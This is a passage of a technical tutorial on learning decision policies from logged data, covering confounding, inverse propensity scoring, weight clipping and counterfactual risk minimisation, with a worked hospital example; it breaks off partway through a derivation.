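# Learning policies from logged decisions: counterfactual risk minimisation, large policy classes and confounding

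## Decisions, logs and confounders: the setting

Off-policy learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that uses records of past decisions to find better decision rules. For example, a hospital has records of which patients it treated and which recovered, and a website has records of which advert each visitor saw and whether they clicked. Either would like to know how a different rule would have done with the same people, and which rule would have done best, before adopting a new one. Economists study much the same problem under the name "policy learning", and computer scientists also call it "batch learning from logged bandit feedback".

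Online advertising is a typical case. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied the engine that places adverts on the results pages of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Testing a change to such an engine with a controlled experiment, which gives the new version to a random share of users, means building that version in full and then waiting, typically for a couple of months. Experiments also have to share a limited amount of traffic. Recommendation systems for news, videos and shopping raise the same problem, and Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, add chatbots, whose answers vary at random from one request to the next. In medicine an experiment may be unethical, or too slow for urgent decisions. Governments face the problem when they assign students to educational programmes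 or inspectors to restaurants, two examples from Athey and Wager's *Efficient Policy Learning* (2017). Economists often give governments policy advice. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, found at least one recommendation in 321 of 471 empirical papers from the American Economic Association's journals.

### One decision at a time

The simplest version of the problem has a single step. A person arrives with a *context* x, which is everything the decision-maker has on file about them. The decision-maker takes an *action* a from a fixed set, and a *reward* r follows, a number that is larger when things turn out better. Then the next person arrives. This is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing a row of slot machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. The setting assumes that one decision has no effect on later contexts. This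 is a simplification, since Bottou and colleagues point out that irrelevant adverts can train users to ignore adverts altogether, and no single row of a log contains that effect.

A *policy* π is a rule that assigns a probability π(a | x) to each action a in each context x. For example, "treat every severe case and nobody else" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The *logging policy* is the rule behind the recorded decisions, which may be a program or the unwritten practice of a group of doctors. The *policy value* V(π) is the average reward if decisions were made according to π.

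In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The action is to treat or not, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not, and mild patients with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not. Treating everybody therefore has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Treating nobody has a value of 0.55, treating only the severe cases 0.65, and treating only the mild ones 0.60.

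In practice a learner chooses from a limited set of candidates, the *policy class* Π. Athey and Wager give practical reasons for limiting it. A budget may not stretch to treating everyone. Emergency medical staff may need a rule simple enough to apply in the field, such as a short decision tree, and considerations of fairness may rule out some of the variables on file. *Regret* measures how far the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best one in the class:

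regret(π̂) = max over π in Π of V(π) − V(π̂)

Regret therefore depends on the policy class as well as on the learner. Treating only the severe cases has a regret of 0.05 if the clinic can choose any rule, but zero if it can treat only half of its patients, because no rule within that limit does better. Economists usually average regret over all the samples a study might have drawn. Opocher points out that a guarantee of this kind applies to the method of producing recommendations and establishes nothing definite about the one recommendation produced from the actual data.

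### What a log leaves out

Most machine learning starts from labelled data, which a log resembles only superficially. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) compares the two. A labelled example pairs an input with the correct answer, so a learner can score every answer it might have given. If the label on a photograph is "cat", then "dog" is wrong. A row of a log records a context, the action taken, its reward and, ideally, the *propensity*, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose that action in that context. It doesn't record a reward for any other action. A news site that showed a reader one list of articles can count how many she opened, but not how many she would have opened from a different list.

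Swaminathan and Joachims describe such data as both biased and incomplete, because most rows record the actions the logging policy chooses most often, and the rewards of the alternatives are missing. (They use losses, where lower is better; changing the sign turns these into rewards.) An A/B test solves both problems by deploying each candidate policy and collecting new data under it, but the organisation was hoping to avoid running one.

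In the clinic, the bias is large enough to reverse the answer. Its doctors treat 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The expected counts for 1,000 patients are below, with recovery rates in brackets. The last row shows what would happen if all 1,000 got the same action.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 450 | 225 (0.50) | 50 | 15 (0.30) |
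| Mild (500) | 50 | 45 (0.90) | 450 | 360 (0.80) |
| All, as logged | 500 | 270 (0.54) | 500 | 375 (0.75) |
| All, same action for everyone | 1,000 | 700 (0.70) | 1,000 | 550 (0.55) |

Under the doctors' present habits, 64.5% of patients recover. Treating everyone would raise that to 70%, and treating no one would lower it to 55%. An analyst who compares the raw averages nevertheless concludes that the clinic should stop treating people, because 54% of treated patients recovered, compared with 75% of untreated patients. The raw averages mislead because nine in ten of the treated patients are severe cases, while nine in ten of the untreated are mild. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

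The same thing happens in real records. Bottou and colleagues retell a 1986 study of 700 patients with kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mainly to patients with small stones, who had better prospects. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. Chatbot logs can mislead in the same way, even without a full reversal. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people with homework questions get more factual answers and are also more engaged users, so factual answers appear to increase engagement whether or not they do.

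### When a log determines a policy's value

The standard way to state what a log must contain uses *potential outcomes*. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the idea and credits the statistician Donald Rubin with applying it to causation. Every patient has two potential rewards, R(1) with treatment and R(0) without, and the effect of treatment on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both on the same patient, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. His statistical way round it is to give up on the individual and ask about averages, since some patients can supply information about R(1) and others about R(0). In this notation the value of a policy is

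V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) R(a) ]

where E averages over the people who arrive and the sum runs over the actions. The data *identify* this value if they are compatible with only one number for it, given the assumptions the analyst is willing to make. Three assumptions are enough.

*Consistency* means that the reward in a row is the potential reward of the recorded action. It can fail when one label covers several different actions. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of heart transplants. If surgeons use different techniques and aftercare, "the outcome with a transplant" has no single meaning. One person's reward must also not depend on the action taken for anyone else, as it would if a vaccine protected the neighbours of the person who received it.

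*Overlap* means that, in every context, each action a candidate policy may choose had a positive chance of entering the log. If the clinic's doctors had treated every severe patient, analysts could not learn from the log how severe patients fare without treatment. Swaminathan and Joachims note that if the logging policy never tries some actions, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however large the log grows. Some proofs need a stronger version. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, require the probability of every action to lie between c and 1 − c in every context, for some constant c above zero. For the clinic, c could be 0.1. Analysts can sometimes check overlap by looking for empty cells in a table like the one above.

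*Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same recorded context, the choice of action is independent of the potential rewards. The context contains every common cause of action and outcome. Epidemiologists call this conditional exchangeability, and economists call it selection on observables. The condition can hold even if the clinic did not record everything its doctors looked at. Hernán and Robins mention that transplant teams match hearts to patients by certain genes. In their example, those genes do not predict death once the patient's condition and treatment are known, so an analysis can leave them out.

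With these conditions the calculation is short. Take one context x and one action a. By unconfoundedness, the average of R(a) over everyone in that context equals its average over those who actually got a. By consistency, that second average is just the average of their recorded rewards, and overlap guarantees that there is somebody to average over. Write Q(a, x) for the result. Then

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Q(a, X) ]

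and everything on the right comes from the log. For "treat everyone", the table gives Q = 225/450 = 0.5 for severe patients and 45/50 = 0.9 for mild ones. Half the patients are severe, so the value is 0.70, which is correct. The raw average had used the same two rates but mixed them nine to one, in the proportions the doctors' choices had produced. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the propensity is an equivalent route to the right figure.

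### Where propensities come from

When a program draws each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded context, unconfoundedness holds by construction, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) observes of its own set-up. The program can also log each action's propensity. Researchers at Bing randomised the positions of top-ranked adverts with this kind of analysis in mind. But Athey and colleagues report that technology firms do not routinely record propensities. Computing them takes a lot of processing when the catalogue is large, and many systems draw an item without calculating its probability. By contrast, many hosted language models can return the probability of the text they generated, though the probability of any single answer is tiny.

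Records of human decisions usually don't include propensities. Doctors don't note their probability of treating each patient, so an analyst has to estimate it. In the clinic, 450 of the 500 severe patients got treatment, which gives an estimate of 0.9 for severe patients. The estimate is only as good as the recorded context. Without the severity column, the same calculation gives 500/1,000 = 0.5 for everybody, which is wrong for every patient. Hess and colleagues therefore distinguish the nominal propensity, which depends only on the recorded context, from the true propensity, which also depends on whatever the record omits.

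### Observed and hidden confounders

When the log records severity, severity is an observed confounder, and we can adjust for it by comparing patients of equal severity. Without that column, it is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influenced both the logged action and the outcome. The log now shows only that 54% of treated and 75% of untreated patients recovered. A clinic where all patients are alike, doctors assign treatment by coin toss, and treatment cuts recovery from 75% to 54% would produce the same log. Treating everyone is the best policy in the original clinic and the worst in this one, and no test on the log can distinguish the two clinics.

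That is why unconfoundedness is the hardest of the three conditions to defend. Hernán and Robins explain that to check it, an analyst would have to know how people who did not get an action would have fared with it, and no log contains that information. Recording more variables makes the assumption more believable but cannot prove it. For instance, doctors might prefer to give scarce transplant hearts to nonsmokers, and an investigator who did not ask about smoking would not notice. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) raise a similar worry about health records, where a new drug may look effective because its recipients already had access to better care.

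Confounding can also affect data from automatic systems when the analyst studies a variable that was not deliberately randomised. In a sample of Bing pages, users clicked the second advert on 7.5% of pages where the engine had rated the top advert as likely to attract clicks, and on 6.2% of the others. When Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the engine's rating of the second advert, the comparison reversed. They suspect that the user's intention influences both numbers, since people who are shopping click more on everything. The second advert's rating is at best a proxy for that intention, and they acknowledge that other unknown confounders might reverse the conclusion again.

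Learning from a log can fail for a purely statistical reason as well as a causal one. Counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), proposed by Swaminathan and Joachims, reweights the log by the propensities and penalises policies whose estimated value is uncertain. Suppose the clinic knows every propensity and has no hidden confounders, but records so much about each patient that no two rows share a context. If the policy class is rich enough to set the action separately for every row, the learner can raise its estimate without discovering whether treatment works, because each row gives the reward for only one action and has no other row to compare it to. A smaller policy class would help with this problem, but it would not help a clinic that never recorded severity. With more data, that clinic would only get more precise estimates of the misleading 0.54 and 0.75.

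## Reweighting the log by propensity scores

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) weights each row of the log to estimate the reward a policy would get. The less likely the logging policy was to make a decision, the more weight that decision gets. In the clinic, only one mild patient in ten got treatment, so each treated mild patient counts as ten. The method requires the propensities but no model of why patients recover.

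### The estimator and its proof

Write π₀(a | x) for the probability that the logging policy chooses action a in context x. The *importance weight* of a row is the candidate policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity, w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x). The IPS estimate is the average weighted reward over the n rows:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

An estimator is unbiased if its average, over all the logs that chance might have produced, equals the true value. Since V̂ is itself an average over rows, it is enough to check a single row:

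(1) E[w r] = E[ Σₐ π₀(a | X) × (π(a | X) / π₀(a | X)) × Q(a, X) ]

(2) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) Q(a, X) ]

(3) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) R(a) ] = V(π)

Line 1 averages over the actions the logging policy might have drawn. Q(a, x) is, as before, the average recorded reward of the people in context x who got action a. Line 2 cancels π₀, which requires overlap. Line 1 leaves out any action with π₀ = 0, so that action's share of the value would be missing from line 2. Line 3 repeats the earlier step from recorded to potential rewards, which requires consistency and unconfoundedness. If the clinic had never recorded severity, lines 1 and 2 would still hold for the propensities it could calculate, but line 3 would fail.

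For "treat everyone", untreated patients get a weight of zero, treated severe patients get 1/0.9 and treated mild patients get 1/0.1. The log has 225 recoveries among treated severe patients and 45 among treated mild patients, so the estimate is (225/0.9 + 45/0.1)/1,000 = (250 + 450)/1,000 = 0.70. For "treat nobody", the estimate is (15/0.1 + 360/0.9)/1,000 = 0.55, and both estimates are correct.

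### Variance and effective sample size

Those figures came from expected counts. A real log of 1,000 patients would depart from them by chance, and if the rows are independent the variance of the estimate is

Var(V̂) = (1/n) ( E[w² r²] − V(π)² )

A small propensity makes the variance large, because the squared weight divides by the propensity squared and averaging over the logged actions cancels only one factor. For "treat everyone", severe patients contribute 0.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.28 to E[w² r²] and mild patients contribute 0.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5. Nearly all the noise comes from the treated mild patients, who are 5% of the rows. The standard error is 0.065, against 0.014 for a trial that treated 1,000 patients. If the doctors had treated only 1% of mild patients, the log would contain about five treated mild patients, each recovery among them would add 0.1 to the estimate, and the standard error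 would be 0.21.

A common summary of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of observations collected under the candidate policy that would give an equally accurate estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the usual approximation to a 1992 report. This approximation divides n by the mean squared weight, and an analyst can compute it from the log as (Σw)²/Σw². For "treat everyone", the mean squared weight is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 ≈ 5.56, so 1,000 rows have an effective sample size of about 180. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) interprets the formula as the expected number of pairs we must draw, choosing rows at random in proportion to their weights, to get a pair in which both rows are the same.

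The table compares four policies for the clinic. The last column gives the exact number of patients a trial of each policy would need to have the same standard error.

| Policy | Value | Standard error of IPS | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size (approximate) | Equivalent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.065 | 5.56 | 180 | 49 |
| Treat nobody | 0.55 | 0.041 | 5.56 | 180 | 151 |
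| Treat severe only | 0.65 | 0.017 | 1.11 | 900 | 759 |
| Treat mild only | 0.60 | 0.075 | 10.00 | 100 | 43 |

The approximation is crude. Treating everyone and treating nobody have the same effective sample size, yet the log is worth three times as many trial patients for one as for the other. Elvira and colleagues object that the formula ignores the rewards, so the same weights can work well for one purpose and very badly for another. The effective sample size it gives also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. The mismatch arises partly because the formula was meant for self-normalised weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. With self-normalised weighting, the log would be worth about 260 trial patients for "treat everyone".

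The table also shows that IPS estimates are most precise for policies close to what the doctors already do. "Treat severe only" is worse than "treat everyone" by 0.05, but the standard error of the difference between their estimates is 0.07, so the clinic would rank the two in the wrong order in roughly one log in four.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) shows that whether a better estimator can avoid this depends on whether contexts repeat. Its results concern the worst case over all reward distributions within given limits. If contexts vary continuously, so that no two rows share one, every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least a constant times the mean squared weight divided by n (for rewards and noise of a fixed size). IPS matches this bound up to a constant factor. In this setting, the mean squared weight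 measures how hard the problem is, and no method can remove it without assuming something about the rewards. If each context appears many times, as in the clinic, simple averages within contexts do better.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, the number of samples needed is about the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the target distribution is from the one sampled. Evaluating a policy that always picks an action the logging policy chose once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 1,000 rows, which is the average number needed to see a single match.

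### Clipping the weights

The simplest way to control the variance is to cap the weights at a threshold M:

V̂_M(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ min(M, wᵢ) rᵢ

When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate. If the clinic sets M = 5, treated mild patients count five times instead of ten, and the expected estimate for "treat everyone" falls from 0.70 to 0.475. With 1,000 rows, the standard error also falls, from 0.065 to 0.034, but this is too small a reduction to make up for the added bias. Clipping would help with only 20 rows, reducing the typical (root mean squared) error from 0.46 to 0.33. As the log grows, the variance shrinks but the bias from a fixed threshold does not, so larger logs justify higher thresholds.

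Clipping affects some policies more than others. "Treat severe only" has no weight above 1.11 and keeps its estimate of 0.65, whereas "treat nobody" drops to 0.475, level with "treat everyone". Swaminathan and Joachims warn that if M is very small, every weight hits the cap and the learner cannot tell the policies apart. They suggest choosing M by validation, starting near the ratio of the largest to the smallest propensity in the log. In the clinic that ratio is 9. With M set to 9, the expected estimate for "treat everyone" would be 0.655, barely above that for "treat severe only".

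### When the propensities are estimates

If nobody recorded the propensities, the analyst has to estimate them and divide the logged rewards by the estimates. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) derives the exact bias this causes. In expectation, IPS multiplies the average reward of each action by the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. The IPS estimate is unbiased if that ratio is 1 everywhere, or if the errors happen to cancel.

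Without the severity column, the clinic estimates a propensity of 0.5 for every patient. For treated patients, the ratio of true to estimated propensity is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if they are severe and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if they are mild. IPS values treating everyone at 270/0.5/1,000 = 0.54 and treating nobody at 375/0.5/1,000 = 0.75. These equal the misleading raw averages, because giving every treated patient the same weight cannot correct the mix of patients.

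Even when the log records the right variables, errors in small propensities matter far more than errors in large ones. If the clinic estimates the chance of treatment for severe patients as 0.85 instead of 0.9, the estimated value of treating everyone rises from 0.70 to 0.715. If it makes an error of the same size for mild patients, using 0.05 instead of 0.1, the estimate rises to 1.15, which is impossible for a recovery rate. Using 0.15 instead lowers the estimate to 0.55. The average of 1.15 and 0.55 is 0.85, so the weights can be wrong on average even when the propensity errors cancel out. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also notes that unbiased estimates of the propensities can still give a biased estimate of value, because weights are ratios.

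Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, limit the effect of small propensity estimates by dividing by the estimate or a floor τ, whichever is larger. (For a deterministic policy, this is the same as clipping the weights at 1/τ.) If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the logging policy chose the candidate's actions with probability at least τ, the bias is at most the root mean squared error of the estimated propensities, divided by τ. No analysis can remove the factor of 1/τ, because if every reward is 1, the true propensity is τ + ε and the estimate is τ, IPS returns (τ + ε)/τ instead of 1, an error of ε/τ. Where the true propensity is below the floor, the method may badly underestimate a policy but does not overestimate it.

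Strehl and colleagues also show that the logging policy need not have randomised. If a website always showed advert A on Monday and advert B on Tuesday, with equal traffic, the log is as good as one produced by a coin toss, provided the visitors on both days come from the same distribution. If Tuesday's visitors were keener to buy, the day of the week would be a confounder.

Regression models of propensities may also assume the wrong formula. *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators* (2017) works through an example with the wrong link function, the curve that turns a score into a probability. Even with unlimited data, the estimated treatment effect had a bias of −0.16 with plain weighting, 0.05 with normalised weights, and −0.02 with a doubly robust estimator, which adds a reward model.

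Estimated propensities can also be better than the true ones. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, when rewards can be learned consistently from the context, IPS is optimal in large samples with suitable estimates of the propensities, but not with the true ones. Suppose that doctors in the clinic happen to treat 60 mild patients instead of 50. With the true propensity, each still counts ten times, so the estimate is too high. With the estimated propensity of 60/500 = 0.12, each counts 8.3 times, which removes this error. The standard error for "treat everyone" falls from 0.065 to 0.025. This improvement relies on having hundreds of patients in each context from which to estimate the propensity.

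### Actions the log never contains

If the clinic's doctors had treated every severe patient, the log would not show how many would recover without treatment. The value of "treat nobody" could be anywhere from 0.40, if none would, to 0.90, if all would. The log would be identical in both cases, so no estimator could distinguish them. IPS would return 0.40 without warning, because it counts the missing rewards as zero.

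Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study how this affects learning. They define a policy's *support divergence* as the average probability it gives to actions that the logging policy never takes. For "treat nobody" in this example it is 0.5. They prove that, for some reward distributions, choosing the policy with the best IPS estimate leaves a regret of at least the largest support divergence in the policy class times the range of the rewards, even with unlimited data. In their illustration, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy has a support divergence of 0.6, the learner may choose it however much data there is, because IPS in effect counts every unlogged action as earning zero, the best possible reward on this scale.

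One option is to forbid unlogged actions. This is safe, but it rules out an action even when the log shows it working well for very similar people, and the system has to consult the old logging policy at every new decision. Another option is to fill in the missing rewards. A conservative analyst assumes the worst possible reward, which IPS already does when rewards are 0 or 1. A bolder one trains a regression on the logged actions and extrapolates. Finally, the learner can keep all the actions but admit only policies whose support divergence is below some limit κ. This limit is fairly easy to enforce because the average importance weight and the support divergence add up to 1 in expectation. For "treat nobody", the average weight would be 0.5, so half of the policy's decisions lie outside the log.

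Sachdeva and colleagues compared these options on photographs in ten classes and on credit-card records. They simulated the logs, setting propensities below 0.01 to zero, so that up to about 80% of actions had no support. Forbidding actions did poorly. Regression usually beat the worst-case assumption, but it did much worse when they hid input features from the regression model. Restricting the policies did well throughout and needed no reward model. Plain IPS got much worse when they shifted the credit-card rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, although this shift doesn't change which policy is best.

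The authors recommend restricting the policies, and I would put it more narrowly: the results support it where analysts distrust their reward model.

Part of its advantage may also come from reducing propensity overfitting, in which a learner raises its estimate by manipulating the sum of the weights. The constraint leads to the same training objective as an earlier method for addressing this problem. None of these options provides information about actions missing from the log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) still lists new actions and fully deterministic logging policies as cases that existing methods cannot handle.

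### Heavy tails and two newer estimators

The standard error describes typical mistakes. An organisation about to adopt a policy may care more about rare, large ones, and importance weights are prone to these. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, ask how large an error one must allow for in order to be right with probability 1 − δ. Write I₂ for the mean squared weight, and suppose it is finite. They prove that in the worst case no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

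√( I₂ log(1/δ) / n )

Plain IPS guarantees only that the error is at most a constant times √( I₂ / (δn) ), and they construct cases in which the error is that large. The two formulas depend on δ differently. At δ = 0.001, √(1/δ) is about 32, while √(log(1/δ)) is about 2.6. In the bad cases a very rare row has an enormous weight, so a log that happens to contain one gives a wildly wrong estimate. Self-normalised weighting has the same problem.

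Their remedy, the *power-mean estimator*, shrinks each weight smoothly towards 1. In its simplest form it replaces w with

w / (1 − λ + λw)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary weight, and for any larger λ it can never exceed 1/λ. Unlike clipping, the formula has no kink, which helps learners that improve a policy by following gradients. With λ set according to n, δ and I₂, the estimator matches the lower bound up to a constant, given enough data. The constants matter at the clinic's scale, however. For "treat everyone", 1,000 rows and δ = 0.05, the recommended λ is about 0.033. A weight of 10 becomes 7.7 and the expected estimate falls to 0.60. The guarantee is only that the estimate is at most 0.43 too high.

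Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, designed an estimator for noisy propensities as well as heavy tails. Instead of altering each weight, it changes how the weighted rewards are averaged:

V̂(π) = (1/λ) log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λ wᵢ rᵢ) ), with λ < 0

Because λ is negative, a very large weighted reward has an exponential close to zero, so a single row can raise the estimate by only a limited amount. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches IPS. The estimator is again biased downward. In a toy test with 1,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution with mean 1, it was 0.16 too low on average, but its mean squared error was 0.06, against 1.02 for the simple average. The theory also covers weighted rewards with infinite variance, although learning is then slower than the usual 1/√n rate.

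To test noisy propensities, Behnamnia and colleagues turned a set of images of handwritten characters into a simulated log and divided the true propensities by random numbers with a mean of 1. With mild noise (a variance of 0.2), the new estimator produced a policy with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for the power mean. With extreme noise (a variance of 100), the accuracies were 86.1% and 85.6%. The logging policy scored 88.1%, so under extreme noise even the best of the seven methods produced a worse policy. When the logging policy was weaker, at 79.4%, the new estimator still improved on it under extreme noise, reaching 82.2%, while two rivals fell below 30%. With exact propensities, the power mean was slightly ahead for both logging policies.

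Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, report an estimator that outperforms strong baselines, particularly when the model of the logging policy is wrong. But the noise in the handwriting experiment was random and unrelated to the rewards, whereas a missing severity column causes systematic errors. It makes the estimated chance of treatment too low for every severe patient and too high for every mild one. Shrinking large weights does not correct these errors, since the clinic's weights would all be only 2.

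## Counterfactual risk minimisation and its guarantee

The IPS estimate of any single policy's value is unbiased, but a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. CRM therefore subtracts a larger penalty from noisier estimates. The penalty comes from a bound that holds for every policy in the class at once, and its strength depends on the size of the class.

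### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose the clinic uses its 1,000 rows to compare 101 rules. One rule, like "treat severe only", has a value of 0.65, estimated with a standard error of 0.017. The other hundred each have a value of 0.60, estimated with a standard error of 0.065, as for "treat everyone". If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of these hundred estimates will be about 0.76 on average. The clinic will almost certainly choose one of the worse rules and expect 76% of patients to recover when only 60% will. If it first subtracts three standard errors from every estimate, the highest of the hundred falls to about 0.57 on average and the better rule's estimate to about 0.60, so the clinic will usually choose the better rule.

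Precision can differ far more than this in real logs. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released a log of 103 million adverts from the advertising company Criteo, with the propensities recorded, in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*. The logging policy's estimated click rate on adverts showing a single product was 53.6 per 10,000, with a 99% margin of error of 0.13. The margin for a policy that picks products uniformly at random was 6.3, about fifty times as wide.

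Variance penalisation predates CRM. Maurer and Pontil (2009) proposed it in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* for ordinary machine learning, which needs no reweighting. In their simplest example (with losses converted to rewards), one option always earns 0.5, and the other earns 1 slightly less than half the time and otherwise 0. A learner that picks the option with the higher average over n samples will sometimes pick the second, and its regret shrinks no faster than 1/√n. With a suitable penalty, regret shrinks like 1/n. In their simulation with 500 options, the penalty helped consistently but only a little.

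They raise the objection that a noisy estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which seems to leave no reason to prefer the more certain of two equal estimates. They answer that the penalised learner's regret depends on the variance of the best option, so the method works well if some optimal option has a small variance. It works badly if the better options are the noisier ones, which they call a somewhat unnatural situation.

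That situation arises naturally with logged decisions, because IPS is least precise for policies far from past practice. "Treat everyone" is the clinic's best policy, but its standard error is nearly four times that of "treat severe only". With 1,000 rows, a penalty of more than about one standard error is enough to put "treat severe only" ahead on average, whereas with 10,000 rows it would take 3.3 standard errors. CRM therefore tends to stay close to past practice until the log is large enough to justify leaving it.

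### A lower limit for every policy at once

The bound that Swaminathan and Joachims prove is for rewards between 0 and 1. Write uᵢ = min(M, wᵢ) rᵢ for the clipped, weighted reward of row i. The clipped estimate V̂_M(π) is the average of the uᵢ. Their sample variance is

S²(π) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − V̂_M(π))² / (n − 1)

Then, for a log of at least 16 rows, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π in the class satisfies

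V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √( 18 S²(π) C / n ) − 15 M C / (n − 1)

where C = log(10 N / δ) measures the *capacity* of the policy class.

N in this formula is a *covering number*, the number of meaningfully different policies in the class. For any 2n context-action pairs, each policy gives a list of 2n numbers, which are its clipped weighted rewards divided by M. N is the number of policies needed to approximate every such list to within 1/n at each entry, for the worst choice of pairs. If the class is finite, N is at most the number of policies in it.

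*Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015), an extended version of the paper, gives the proof, which closely follows Maurer and Pontil. For a single policy, a classical result, Bennett's inequality, bounds the gap between an average and its expected value. The bound has one term that depends on the true variance and a second, smaller term that shrinks like 1/n. Nobody can observe the true variance, so Maurer and Pontil replaced it with the sample variance, which made the second term at least seven times as large. The last term of the CRM bound is a version of that second term for a whole class of policies.

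To cover the whole class, the proof introduces a hypothetical second log of the same size and swaps rows between the two logs at random. For one policy, the chance that the estimates from the two logs differ by more than a margin is at most 5e^(−t), where a larger t means a wider margin. Since N policies can stand in for the whole class, the chance that the estimates differ by more than the margin for at least one policy is at most 5N e^(−t). Introducing the second log doubles this bound to 10N e^(−t). Setting that equal to δ gives t = log(10N/δ), which is C. Since clipping only lowers the expected estimate here, a lower limit on the clipped value is also a lower limit on the true one.

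The bound's constants are large, so it needs many rows to be informative. For the clinic's four policies from the earlier table, with δ = 0.05 and M = 10, which leaves every weight intact, C is log(800), or about 6.7. With 1,000 rows and an estimate of 0.70, the bound guarantees that "treat everyone" has a value of at least 0.70 − 0.72 − 1.00 = −1.02, which is uninformative because a recovery rate can't be negative. The guaranteed value rises to 0.37 with 10,000 rows and 0.62 with 100,000. The bound covers only chance errors and assumes the propensities are correct, so it gives no protection against a hidden confounder.

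### The CRM objective

Within one policy class, the capacity C and the last term are the same for every policy. The learner can ignore the last term when comparing policies and treat √(18C) as a constant λ. This gives the CRM objective: choose the policy that maximises

V̂_M(π) − λ √( S²(π) / n )

With λ = 0, this is plain IPS with clipping. The name is modelled on structural risk minimisation, an older principle for ordinary supervised learning that also selects the candidate with the best guaranteed performance.

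For the clinic's four policies, the bound implies a λ of about 11. This is so cautious that "treat everyone" would need about 112,000 rows to overtake "treat severe only". Swaminathan and Joachims instead choose λ by validation, training with several values and comparing the results on rows held back from training. They suggest limiting the search to values that keep the penalised estimate of the logging policy positive. Above that limit, a policy that never chooses a logged action would beat the logging policy, because its estimate and variance are both zero. In the clinic, the limit is about 43.

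The learner has to estimate the variance in the penalty from the same log. If the log happens to lack a rare row with an enormous weight, the sample variance will be too small. Lefortier and colleagues checked their log by testing whether the importance weights averaged 1, as they should. For the uniformly random policy with one product per advert, the weights averaged 0.982 with a margin of 0.012, so the 99% interval excluded 1. When adverts had three or more products, they judged the intervals unreliable for policies far from the logging policy. The last term of the full bound allows for such cases, but the CRM objective omits it.

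### Why the scale of the rewards matters

Because IPS counts actions missing from the log as earning zero, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy wins, which never happens in ordinary supervised learning. Suppose the clinic scores a recovery as 0 and a failure to recover as −1, and its records are so detailed that every patient has a different context. If a policy gives each logged patient a different treatment from the one they received, all its importance weights are zero. Its estimate is therefore 0, the same as if every patient recovered. Its sample variance is also zero, so the variance penalty is zero too. No policy can score higher, and the learner can find this one without using any information about which patients recovered.

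The fix is to rescale the rewards so that the worst possible one is 0 and the best is 1:

r′ = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

In the original notation, this puts losses between −1 and 0. With zero as the worst reward, a policy that avoids the log gets the lowest possible estimate instead of the highest. Only the shift matters here, since dividing by a constant does not affect which policy wins. The reasoning rests on an inequality that holds in every context:

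E_π[r] ≥ r_min + E_π₀[ (r − r_min) min(M, w) ]

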